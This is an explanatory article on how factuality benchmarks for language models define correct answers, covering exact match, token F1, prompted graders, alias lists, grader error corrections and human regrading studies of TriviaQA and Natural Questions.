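# How the definition of a correct answer changes the results of factuality benchmarks

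## How factuality benchmarks decide what counts as true

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions or writing tasks that researchers use to measure how often a language model states facts correctly. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, produce fluent text whether or not it is true, and people usually call the false statements hallucinations. The result of a benchmark is a number, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly or a hallucination rate, which is the share of its responses labeled false. Companies publish these numbers when they release models, and researchers use them to compare models.

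Every factuality score rests on a working definition of truth. Benchmark builders cannot check each response against the world, so they store an answer to each question, called the gold answer or reference answer, and set a rule for comparing responses with it. Researchers call such a rule an operationalization. Any sensible rule would grade most responses the same way, but the grades for the rest depend on small choices that rarely appear next to the headline score.

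### One question, from writing to score

Suppose a question writer reads in a museum catalogue that the Estonian painter Liisa Varnik (an invented example) died in Tallinn in 1911. The writer asks, "In which city did the painter Liisa Varnik die?" and records "Tallinn" as the gold answer. This wording requires a city, whereas "Where did she die?" would also allow a street, a hospital or a country. For this reason, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) made their question writers specify "which city" or "which company" when they built SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*.

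If an encyclopedia gives Tartu instead, the question writer can drop the question, accept both cities, or keep the catalogue's answer. Dropping it avoids choosing between the sources, but a benchmark that drops every such question no longer tests the facts on which a model's training texts disagree. If the writer keeps the catalogue's answer, a model that learned the encyclopedia's version is marked wrong.

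The model then responds to the question, and a grader labels the response. The grader may be a string rule, a trained classifier, a prompted language model or a person. Software counts the labels and divides by a total to get the reported rate.

The grader makes most of the borderline decisions. If the gold answer is "Tallinn", a model may answer "Reval", an alias from the city's older German name. It may answer "Estonia", which is true but less specific than the question asked for, or "Kalamaja", which a grader can accept only if it knows that Kalamaja is a district of Tallinn. A model may also add a false claim, as in "Tallinn, in 1914", where the city is right but the year is wrong, and the grader can't check the year against a gold answer that doesn't include one. True additions are also hard to grade. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and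 colleagues, 2026) points out that a claim can lack support in the reference without being false. Finally, the model may abstain, and someone has to decide whether to count an abstention as a failure, as a lesser failure or not at all.

### Exact match, token F1 and the prompted grader

Two string rules dominated question answering before language models became good enough to grade. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, used both for their set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Exact match is the percentage of responses that are identical to any one of the gold answers, after the software has stripped punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the response and the gold answer as unordered bags of words (tokens) and computes two shares: precision P, the share of the response's words that also occur in the gold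 answer, and recall R, the share of the gold answer's words that also occur in the response. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Where a question has several gold answers, the best match counts, and the benchmark averages over questions.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also applied the two rules to people, treating one crowdworker's answer as the prediction and the other workers' answers as the correct ones. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Exact match rejected nearly a quarter of the human answers, mostly because of inessential words, as with "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". Few of the mismatches were real disagreements.

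A prompted language-model grader receives the question, the gold answer, the response, written instructions and worked examples, and returns a label. Wei and colleagues use three labels. A response is *correct* if it fully contains the gold answer and does not contradict it. It is *incorrect* if it contradicts the gold answer in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged. It is *not attempted* if it neither fully gives the gold answer nor contradicts it.

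The table applies all three graders to eight possible responses about Varnik. The last column follows from the written definitions, but a real language model may depart from them.

| Response (gold answer: "Tallinn") | Exact match | Token F1 | Prompted grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | 1 | 1.00 | correct |
| Reval | 0 | 0.00 | correct, if the grader recognizes the alias |
| Tallinn, Estonia | 0 | 0.67 | correct |
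| Tallinn, in 1914 | 0 | 0.50 | correct (the gold answer has no year to contradict) |
| Estonia | 0 | 0.00 | not attempted |
| Tartu | 0 | 0.00 | incorrect |
| Probably Tallinn, possibly Tartu | 0 | 0.40 | incorrect |
| I don't know | 0 | 0.00 | not attempted |

If these eight responses made up a whole test, the model would score 12.5% on exact match, 32% on token F1 and 50% with the prompted grader. Token F1 also has a weakness the table doesn't show. It gives "not Tallinn" 0.67, the same score as "Tallinn, Estonia".

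The prompted grader is the most sensible of the three, but its rule is the hardest to state exactly, because much of it is in the worked examples. Wei and colleagues' prompt requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. If the gold answer for a paper's citation count is "120k", then 115k and 124k are correct, 113k is incorrect, and "around 100k" counts as not attempted. But an example meant to illustrate missing units accepts "1.75" for a person 1.73 metres tall, which breaks this rule.

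With three labels there is also more than one rate to report. In the table the prompted grader gives four correct, two incorrect and two not attempted. *Overall correct* is 4 out of 8, or 50%. *Correct given attempted* leaves out the abstentions and comes to 4 out of 6, or 67%. The hallucination rate is 25% of all responses or 33% of attempted ones, so a hallucination rate without its total means little. Wei and colleagues combine overall correct and correct given attempted into an F-score, again a harmonic mean but unrelated to word overlap. With c correct, i incorrect and n not attempted responses,

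F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n),

which gives 0.57 here. They note that this score rewards a guess whenever the model has a better than even chance of being right. The formula in fact implies a lower bar: a guess raises the expected score once its chance of success exceeds half the current F-score, or about 29% in this example.

### Where the accepted names come from

Exact match can accept "Reval" only if it is stored as a second gold answer. Writing lists of accepted answers by hand is slow, and benchmark builders often take them from Wikipedia's redirects, which are titles that forward the reader to another article. Many redirects are aliases, such as "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", which forwards to "Pelé". But editors create redirects to help readers find pages, and Wikipedia's redirect guideline lists many purposes besides aliases. "Condoleeza Rice" is a misspelling, "Symbiont" forwards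 to "Symbiosis", a related word with a different meaning, and "Honey Lantree" forwards to The Honeycombs, the band she played in. A benchmark that accepted every redirect as an alias would mark "Honey Lantree" correct when the correct answer is the band.

Wikidata, a database from the same Wikimedia movement, has more structure. Each thing has an entry, called an item, with a permanent identifier (Earth is Q2), one main label per language, and a list of aliases, such as "Tellus" and "Blue Planet" for Earth. The item also holds statements, such as a place of death, ideally with a reference. Labels need not be unique. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Glossary* gives the example of the many places called Cambridge, so software that looks up an entity by name alone can retrieve the wrong one. The opposite mistake, treating two people's records as one, is called a wrong entity merge. An item can also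 hold several statements about the same property, which editors can rank as preferred, normal or deprecated. Wikidata records whether a claim appears in a source, not whether it is correct. A benchmark builder who takes only the top-ranked place of death for Varnik therefore lets a Wikidata editor decide between Tallinn and Tartu.

### Measuring agreement between labellers

Because graders make mistakes, researchers usually have people label a sample of the same responses and then report how well the labels agree. Raw agreement is a poor measure when one label is rare. If two labellers each mark 5% of responses as false, entirely at random, they will still agree on 90.5% of them. Kappa corrects for this. With A for the observed share of agreement and E for the share expected by chance,

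κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, the most common version, calculates E, the agreement expected by chance, from how often each labeller uses each label. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians label 20 fetal heart traces. Both call 6 traces abnormal and 11 normal, and they differ on 3, so A, the observed agreement, is 17/20 = 0.85. One labels 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so E is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. Valjakka and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 between two people who judged whether 300 model answers contained hallucinations.

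Kappa does not distinguish false rejections (right answers marked wrong), which lower a benchmark score, from false acceptances (wrong answers marked right), which raise it.

### When the grader is wrong

Let p be a model's true accuracy, s the share of its right answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. Accepted answers come from both groups, so the measured accuracy is

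m = sp + f(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their example, s is 0.9 and f is 0.3, so a model with a true accuracy of 40% scores 54%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84%. Scores are too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for models above it. The correction requires a grader that does better than chance, meaning that s is greater than f. If s equals f, every model gets the same score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets the same condition for using the correction.

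If s and f are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (s − f). In Lee and colleagues' example, a true gap of 50 points shrinks to 30. The models stay in the same order, apart from sampling noise, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from that noise. With s − f at 0.6, a benchmark needs roughly 2.8 times as many questions to detect the same difference. The usual defence of an imperfect grader is that it preserves this order, which is fair as long as s and f are the same for every model.

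There is often no good reason to expect a grader to accept the same share of right answers from every model. Suppose the grader never accepts a wrong answer. Model A has a true accuracy of 0.60 and tends to write names the way the benchmark stores them, so the grader accepts 95% of its right answers. Model B has a true accuracy of 0.66 but tends to use full names and older place names, so the grader accepts only 80% of its right answers. Model A scores 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, and Model B scores 0.80 × 0.66 ≈ 0.53. Model B is more accurate but ranks second, and the grader would have to accept more than about 86% of its right answers for it to rank first. Adding more questions would not fix the ranking, because the error is systematic.

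Correcting both scores with one average acceptance rate doesn't put A and B in the right order either. Dividing by 0.875 gives 0.65 for A and 0.60 for B, which slightly widens the gap. Recovering the correct values of 0.60 for A and 0.66 for B requires a separate s for each.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this reversal in real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam benchmark, with two larger models as graders. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the raw grader scores put it 12.7 points lower with one grader and 11.5 points lower with the other. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened these deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The graders were very bad at judging Gemma's answers, with s − f at 0.09 and 0.18, against 0.38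 and 0.53 for Qwen. This is an extreme case, and a grader that only has to compare a short response with a gold answer should do much better. Wei and colleagues, for instance, read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. But a low average error rate does not show that the errors fall evenly on all models, and uneven errors can change a ranking.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of each model's responses and to estimate s and f separately for each model. With s at 0.9, f at 0.3 and a raw score of 0.3, Lee and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 human-labelled responses to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points, even with an unlimited number of test questions. A 10-point interval is still wider than the six-point gap between A and B.

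### When the gold answer is wrong

A perfect grader does not help if the gold answer is false. Suppose that 3% of a benchmark's gold answers are wrong, which is about what Wei and colleagues estimate for SimpleQA, that these questions are no harder or easier than the rest, and that no model ever reproduces the wrong answer. Every response to those questions then counts as an error. If a model is truly wrong at a rate w, its measured error rate is

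0.03 + 0.97w.

Suppose 3% of a benchmark's gold answers are wrong and a model is marked wrong on all of those questions. If the model is truly wrong half the time, its measured error rate is 51.5%, and the questions with wrong gold answers account for about 6% of its measured errors. That 6% overstates their effect, because the model would have missed half of those questions under a correct key too. If the model is truly wrong only 3% of the time, its measured error rate is 5.9%, and about half of the errors come from wrong gold answers. The same share of wrong gold answers therefore has a small effect on the results of a hard benchmark but a large effect on those of an easy one. A benchmark also becomes less trustworthy as models improve, even if its questions stay the same.

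In the grader formula, these wrong gold answers lower s to 0.97 for every model and leave f at zero, so the order of the models stays the same. But if a model reproduces the wrong answers, perhaps because it was trained on the same mistaken web page that the question writer used, it can gain up to three points over a more accurate model, which is enough to change the order near the top of a leaderboard.

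Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, sampled questions from fifteen older benchmarks in this easy range, mostly mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each one that at least one model missed. On most of the fifteen, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from wrong gold answers or badly written questions. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they removed 26 questions and corrected the answer to one. Their count is a lower bound, because they would have missed any wrong gold answer that every model reproduced. The last few percent of errors are not all noise, though, since every model they tested still made mistakes on most of the cleaned benchmarks.

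## Aliases and redirects in TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD

Natural Questions is a benchmark of real Google searches with short answers from Wikipedia. When asked who runs Apple, one model trained on it answered "Tim Cook", but exact match marked the response wrong because the stored gold answer was "Timothy Donald Cook". *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) measured how much such rejections lowered a model's score on Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected TriviaQA's 95,000 questions from trivia and quiz-league websites.

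Si and colleagues looked up each gold answer by name in Freebase, a large database of entities, and added all the aliases listed there to the gold answers. For "Sun Life Stadium", they added "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Park" and other names for the same stadium. For TriviaQA's main result, they used aliases that the benchmark's builders had already taken from Wikipedia. They then scored the same responses against both the original list and the longer one. The responses came from a system typical of the time, which retrieved Wikipedia passages and copied a short span of text from one of them.

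| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answers per question, original | 1.00 | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| Gold answers per question, with aliases | 14.03 | 13.04 | 5.60 |
| Share of gold answers with aliases in the database | 88% | 72% | 32% |
| Exact match, original list | 49.9 | 34.9 | 18.9 |
| Exact match, with aliases | 54.7 | 36.4 | 19.6 |

Much of the difference between the datasets comes from the kind of answer they ask for, because only things with names have aliases. Joshi and colleagues found that 93% of 200 TriviaQA answers they examined were titles of Wikipedia articles. SQuAD's question writers could choose any stretch of a passage as the answer, including a clause or a quantity, and the database had aliases for only a third of their answers.

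The Natural Questions result is harder to explain, because the list of accepted answers grew more than sevenfold but the score rose by only 1.5 points. One reason is that several annotators had worked on each question and had already recorded some variants, such as "Lenin" and "Chairman Lenin". Another is probably that an alias helps only if the system produces it, and the wording often matched already because the annotators and the system both copied their answers from Wikipedia. TriviaQA's answers were not written from a particular passage, which left more room for mismatches.

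The TriviaQA gain should also be interpreted differently from the other two, because Joshi and colleagues counted Wikipedia aliases as valid answers from the start. The 49.9 is the score the system would have had without those aliases, so TriviaQA results that used the full list don't need 4.8 points added. Natural Questions had no such list, so published scores for similar systems were probably a point or two too low.

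### Wikipedia's aliases and Freebase's aliases

Si and colleagues also graded one TriviaQA system with different alias sources. It scored 49.31 with single answers, 51.75 with Freebase aliases and 54.13 with Wikipedia aliases. Freebase aliases raised the score only about half as much as Wikipedia aliases, mainly because fewer of TriviaQA's answers matched a Freebase entry than a Wikipedia title. Choosing a database is therefore a labelling decision, since the choice between these two determined whether the response counted as right for roughly one question in forty.

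The choice of alias database can even affect a ranking. Si and colleagues trained two more versions of the system. Training normally treats a passage as useful if it contains the gold answer, and they extended this to passages containing an alias, from Wikipedia in one version and Freebase in the other. When answers were scored against Wikipedia aliases, the Wikipedia-trained version led by 55.27 to 54.57. With Freebase aliases, the Freebase-trained version led by 52.52 to 52.23. The second margin is small enough to be noise, but the choice of database could matter when scores are this close.

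Redirects include many things that are not aliases, so a builder also has to decide how much to clean the list. *CIS at TAC Cold Start 2015* (2018) describes a system for extracting facts about people and organizations. The system removed aliases that were shorter than a minimum length and aliases that belong to a different type of entity. The second filter would remove "Honey Lantree" as a name for her band, since she is a person and the band is an organization.

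Huang (2022), in *'Tis but Thy Name*, took aliases from another source, the words that Wikipedia editors use to link to an article. These need filtering too, because editors often link from an ordinary word that isn't a name. With a filter that removed dictionary words pointing to named things, 98% of the labels in a small sample agreed with human judgement, compared with 91% without it. Both figures overstate the aliases' accuracy, because half of each 50-pair sample consisted of names paired at random as examples of non-aliases, which are easy to label correctly. If all the errors were among the supposed aliases, 18% of those were wrong without the filter and 4% with it.

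### Whether a longer list raises scores trivially

Adding names to a list of accepted answers can never lower a score, because any response that matched before still matches. Si and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a list of all possible strings would give every model 100%. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that grading has improved, and someone has to read the newly accepted responses to check whether they are correct.

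They sampled fifty newly accepted responses from each dataset. All fifty were right on TriviaQA, 48 on Natural Questions and 47 on SQuAD. Of the other five, two were wrong, two were debatable and one answered a defective question. The rise in scores therefore comes almost entirely from correct responses. Fifty is a small sample, but it is enough here. If more than about 6% of the newly accepted TriviaQA responses were wrong, the sample would probably have contained one, and 6% of the 4.8-point gain is only 0.3 points.

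Their other, weaker reply is that aliases must carry real information, because training with them makes a system better even when it is scored against the original, stricter list. The score rose from 34.9 to 35.8 on Natural Questions, but it changed by only 0.1 on TriviaQA and fell from 18.9 to 18.3 on SQuAD.

To find out why, Si and colleagues read fifty training passages per dataset that counted as useful only because of an alias. The alias was a correct answer in 48 cases for Natural Questions and 41 for TriviaQA, but in only 31 for SQuAD. One SQuAD question asked which city in France a torch relay had started from. The gold answer was Paris, and the database wrongly listed "France" as an alias. Another asked for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club. The gold answer was "the people's club", and the list added "Everton F. C.", which is a correct name for the club but doesn't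 answer the question. In ten of SQuAD's sixteen wrong cases, the alias was likewise a valid name that didn't answer the question. Si and colleagues suspect these cases arose because the question writers worked from Wikipedia paragraphs, and an article's opening paragraph often gives its subject's other names, which make easy questions.

The Everton case shows a limit of taking aliases from a database. The database can record that two names refer to the same thing, but not whether a name answers a particular question. The same lists would have accepted "Everton F. C." from a model during testing. The test sample had few errors only because a trained model seldom answers a question about a nickname with the name in the question. The 145 right answers out of 150 therefore describe only the aliases that one system produced, and don't show that 97% of the names on the lists would be correct answers.

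One of the debatable responses was to a question about who sang "Tell Me Something Good". The gold answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and the model answered "Rufus". Chaka Khan was the vocalist and a member of the band Rufus, so the response covers the performers but omits the person most listeners would think of. Si and colleagues could not agree whether it would satisfy someone who had asked. A better database would not have settled this, because they disagreed about how complete an answer has to be.

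TriviaQA's own lists contain odder entries. In a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, one question asks for the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*. The answer is Vienna, and the accepted aliases include "Capital of Austria" and "Government of Vienna". The aliases for the musical *Hair* include "Human hair" and "Curly hair", and those for Huey Lewis's backing band, The News, include "New Zealand current events". In each case the software matched the answer to the wrong Wikipedia article (a wrong entity merge). The extra names do little harm, because a model is very unlikely to give "Curly hair" as the name of a musical. Missing names matter more, because the list for The News does not contain "Huey Lewis and the News", so exact match would reject the band's full name.

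### Right answers that no alias covers

Joshi and colleagues read 100 responses that TriviaQA's scoring marked wrong despite its aliases. Three were valid answers missing from the alias list, and another twelve were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". Their system copied its answers from a text, whereas today's models write their own and can phrase a correct answer in more ways than any list of names can cover.

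Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, scored the same responses with exact match, including all stored aliases, and with a prompted language model. These are their results for two Llama models on a subset of questions that leaves out many of the easiest:

| | Exact match with aliases | Prompted grader |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0 | 66.3 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 72.8 | 82.7 |
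| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 70B | 25.4 | 44.6 |

The gap that remains after aliases is about 10 points on TriviaQA and 17 to 19 on Natural Questions, far more than aliases had added in 2021. Extra words in the responses explain much of it. The prompted grader is unlikely to be inflating these figures, since 13 of its 14 disagreements with a human check, on 200 responses to a related benchmark, were false rejections. Two of the false rejections came from the alias list. The list gave "Lonnie Donegan" and "Anthony James Donegan" as correct answers, but the grader treated both names as required and rejected a response that gave only the first, which exact match would have accepted.

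Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, extended the alias method by looking up names for the response as well as for the gold answer, so that "Eros" could match "Cupid" from either side. They tested three models on three benchmarks. Exact match rose by at most 4.4 points, and the order of the models stayed the same on every benchmark. (One score fell slightly, which a longer list cannot cause, so something else must have differed between the runs.)

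Replacing exact match with a trained classifier had a much larger effect. On Natural Questions, LLaMA 2 7B went from last place with 4.4% to first with 82.8%. The second score is not believable, because Llama 3.1 8B, a later model of about the same size, gets 40% on Natural Questions with Sok and colleagues' grader. The classifier was almost certainly accepting many wrong answers. Li and colleagues find the new rankings more sensible in general, because they tend to favour newer and larger models, but this reversal is only evidence that the choice of grader matters, not of which model knew more.

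### Counting correct answers in "Inside-Out"

The same problem affects research on facts that a model encodes but does not give in its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions from Wikidata. The questions covered four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. The study avoided relations such as place of death, where a city, a state and a country could all be right. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the answer produced by always choosing the most likely next word.

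Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a question, K, as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can be external, such as the probability that the model generates the answer, or it can come from a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, a difference they call hidden knowledge. In 9% of questions, the probe scored the gold answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 answers sampled from the model was correct.

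Both findings depend on which answers count as correct. Gekhman and colleagues accepted exact matches automatically, had a language model grade the rest using step-by-step instructions, and checked some of its grades by hand. For the spouse relation, there were 669 exact matches. The grader accepted another 2,887 answers, and 129 of the 135 they read (95.5%) were correct. At that rate, about 2,757 of the accepted answers were correct. The grader rejected 311,324 answers, and all 135 they read were wrong. The estimated total is therefore about 3,426 correct answers, less than a fifth of them exact matches.

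| Relation | Share of right answers found by exact match | Share of answers accepted by the full procedure that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 19.5% | 96.4% |
| Manufacturer | 18.6% | 90.8% |
| Author | 35.0% | 94.0% |
| Record label | 39.6% | 100% |

The total of about 315,000 spouse answers must count each distinct wording only once, because the three models produced well over a million. Exact match can accept hardly more than one wording per question, however often the model repeats it, so its share would be higher than 19.5% if every sampled response were counted. On the other hand, any correct answers among those rejected would mean that exact match missed even more. Finding none in a sample of 135 still allows for an error rate of up to about 2%, and 2% of 311,324 is more than 6,000, which exceeds the whole estimate of 3,426. The real number is probably much smaller, since none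 of the 540 rejected answers checked across the four relations was correct.

Gekhman and colleagues did not repeat their main analysis with exact match, so its effect has to be inferred from their other figures. For 56% of questions, none of the samples was correct, and for 64%, none matched the gold answer. In the difference, about 8% of questions, the model gave a correct answer but only in different words, and exact match would mark all of those samples wrong. The paper reports that for 9% of questions, the correct answer was perfectly ranked but never generated. With the same probe, exact match would keep all of that 9% and add some of the 8%, for a total between 9% and 17%. The paper's most striking claim, that a model can know an answer it never generates, would therefore look stronger under exact match, the worse grader.

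In one of their examples, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, and the gold answer is "Volvo Buses". Gemma 2 9B never generated that answer in 1,000 attempts, but it did generate "Volvo", which the grader accepted. Under exact match, "Volvo" would be wrong, and the question would count as one where the model knows the fact perfectly but never states it.

The effect on the 40% gap is less clear. Rescoring the six published answers to this question with "Volvo" marked wrong leaves the probe's K at 1. K for one external score, the probability of generating an answer, falls from 0.375 to 0, which widens the gap between it and the probe. K for the best external score, the probability the model gives when asked whether an answer is correct, rises from 0.625 to 0.8, which narrows the gap.

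Later work supports the idea that models store facts they fail to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and concluded that recall, rather than storage, now limits their factual accuracy. Models that reasoned before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not state directly. Sok and colleagues gave the model the first token of the gold answer (a word or part of a word) and let it finish. On Natural Questions, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 35.4% to 58.2% with the prompted grader and from 18.9% to 38.4% with exact match. The gain was about 20 points with either grader, although the starting scores differed by 16.5 points.

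## Human regrading of Natural Questions answers

Alias lists recover a correct answer only when it is another name for the gold answer. Counting all the correct answers that exact match rejects requires people to read the responses. Researchers have done this more than once for Natural Questions, and each time the ranking of some systems changed.

### The EfficientQA ratings

In 2020 the EfficientQA competition asked teams to answer Natural Questions, mostly with systems of limited size, and scored them by exact match against up to five gold answers per question. Three raters then labelled the leading systems' responses as definitely correct, possibly correct (right on some reading of the question) or definitely incorrect, and the majority decided. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, report these percentages for two close pairs of systems:

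| System | Exact match | Definitely correct | Definitely or possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft UnitedQA | 54.0 | 65.8 | 78.1 |
| Facebook Hybrid | 53.9 | 67.4 | 79.9 |
| UCL and Facebook, under 500 MiB | 33.4 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Naver RDR, under 500 MiB | 32.1 | 42.2 | 55.0 |

Microsoft and Facebook were nearly tied on exact match, so their swap in rank means little. The swap between the two small systems is more informative. UCL and Facebook's system won the track by exact match, but Naver's won by human rating. UCL and Facebook's system looked up the most similar question in a large database, which included Natural Questions' own question-answer pairs, and returned the stored answer. Naver's copied a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. Returning stored answers probably raises the exact-match score by reproducing the benchmark's wording more often.

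The raters agreed fairly well on whether a response was definitely correct (kappa 0.71), but much less on whether a question was ambiguous (0.23). All three raters called the question "who has the most superbowl rings" ambiguous, since it could mean a player, any person including coaches, or a team, and each gave the answer "Pittsburgh Steelers" a different label. Min and colleagues also compared the systems on only the questions that no rater found ambiguous, about half of them, and concluded that the ranking stayed the same. In their figures, however, Microsoft's system drops from second to third, scoring 78.2 against 79.1 for a smaller Facebook system.

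### Twelve systems and 301 questions

The EfficientQA systems all gave short answers, but by 2023 researchers were also testing language models that answered from memory, often in full sentences. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested twelve systems on 301 questions drawn at random from the 3,610 test questions in the open version of Natural Questions, which supplies no passage to read. Ten of the systems retrieved Wikipedia passages and took a short answer from them. The other two were both OpenAI's InstructGPT, one prompted with the question alone and the other also given 64 example questions and answers.

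The systems produced 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers judged every pair using a search engine, without knowing which system had written the answer or whether it was a gold answer. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or had an answer that changes over time. A third person judged those 202, and the majority decided. The team then added the accepted answers to the gold answers and rescored all twelve systems.

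They also tried automatic graders. BEM is a small classifier trained to judge whether two answers to a question are equivalent. InstructGPT and GPT-4 served as prompted graders. These are the scores for five of the twelve systems:

| System | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as grader | GPT-4 as grader | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
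| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 73.1 |
| EMDR2 | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| *Rank correlation with people, all twelve* | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | |

Human regrading moved InstructGPT with examples from eleventh place to first, ahead of EMDR2, the best system by exact match. Its 2.7-point lead is eight questions out of 301, too few to show which system is better, especially since two careful people disagreed on about one in seven question-answer pairs. But InstructGPT had trailed by 19 points under exact match, and the loss of that deficit is much stronger evidence that the grading method affects the comparison.

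The cause is that exact match rejected correct answers at different rates for different systems. Regrading only added gold answers, so every answer that exact match had accepted still counted as correct. Dividing a system's exact-match score by its human score therefore gives the share of its correct answers that exact match had accepted. That share is 73% for EMDR2 and roughly 70% to 78% for all ten retrieval systems. For InstructGPT it is 45% with examples and 18% without. The retrieval systems had learned the benchmark's short answer style from its training questions, while InstructGPT had at most 64 examples to learn it from. Those examples raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its human score by only 4, so most of the apparent gain came from the format of the answers.

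The rank correlation in the last row is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of systems, counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D), and, if there are no ties, equals

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Exact match's tau of 0.23 means it ordered only about six in ten pairs of systems the same way people did. Token F1 did slightly better, at 0.37. But recalculating tau for exact match on the ten retrieval systems alone gives about 0.65. Exact match ranked systems tolerably when they phrased their answers alike, but failed when a system with a different style was included.

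Kamalloo and colleagues also had people regrade seven systems' answers to 444 questions from a 2002 competition, whose gold answers are patterns that cover several wordings. Pattern matching and human grading ranked the systems the same way except for the order of the two InstructGPT versions, but the pattern-matching scores were still 9.9 points too low on average. A system built in 2002 beat all seven under pattern matching, while human grading put both InstructGPT versions two to three points ahead of it. That lead is doubtful because the 2002 system's answers were apparently not regraded.

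### Why exact match rejected 493 right answers

People accepted 493 answers that matched no gold answer. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by the reason for the mismatch:

| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | 50.3% | "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" |
| Question with many possible answers | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly, missing from the gold answers |
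| Different granularity | 15.0% | "1960" or "July 4, 1960" for the date of the 50th star on the US flag |
| Ambiguous question or wrong gold answer | 14% | "Mestizos" for the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the gold answer was "K'iche" |

Only 9.3% of the 493 answers were different names for the same entity, which helps explain why alias lists added so little on Natural Questions. Another 11.4% differed by a few inessential words, such as "in the Gospel of Luke" for "Gospel of Luke", and 10.1% were explanations that contained the gold answer word for word. These shares depend on which systems were tested. InstructGPT without examples gave 177 right answers that exact match rejected, so it may account for more than a third of the 493.

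A better grader can recognize equivalent wording. Granularity is harder because someone has to decide how precise an answer the question calls for. For a list question, the benchmark has to store every acceptable item or leave the grader to judge items it doesn't store. No grader can make up for a wrong gold answer. As a grader, InstructGPT rejected only 149 of the 493 answers, while GPT-4 rejected 137 and BEM 217. Consistent with these limits, all three did nearly as badly as exact match on ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers, and they also struggled with lists.

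Judging each item separately can improve the grading of lists. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with list answers, does this with a prompted grader, which agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 items. This helps when a response contains several items, but the grader still needs a reasonably complete list to compare them with.

### Wrong answers that model graders accepted

Model graders also accepted wrong answers. People judged 86 of the answers InstructGPT gave without examples in its prompt to be wrong. Many were long statements with extra details, and 47 contained information that Kamalloo and colleagues could not attribute to any source. InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47 when used as a grader, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

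These false acceptances were enough to reverse a comparison. People scored InstructGPT 4 points lower without examples than with them, but InstructGPT as a grader scored it 9 points higher without them. The grader was the same model that had written the answers, but favouritism can't fully explain the reversal, since it also underrated the version with examples by 8 points. It seems to have been too lenient with long, detailed answers and too strict with short ones.

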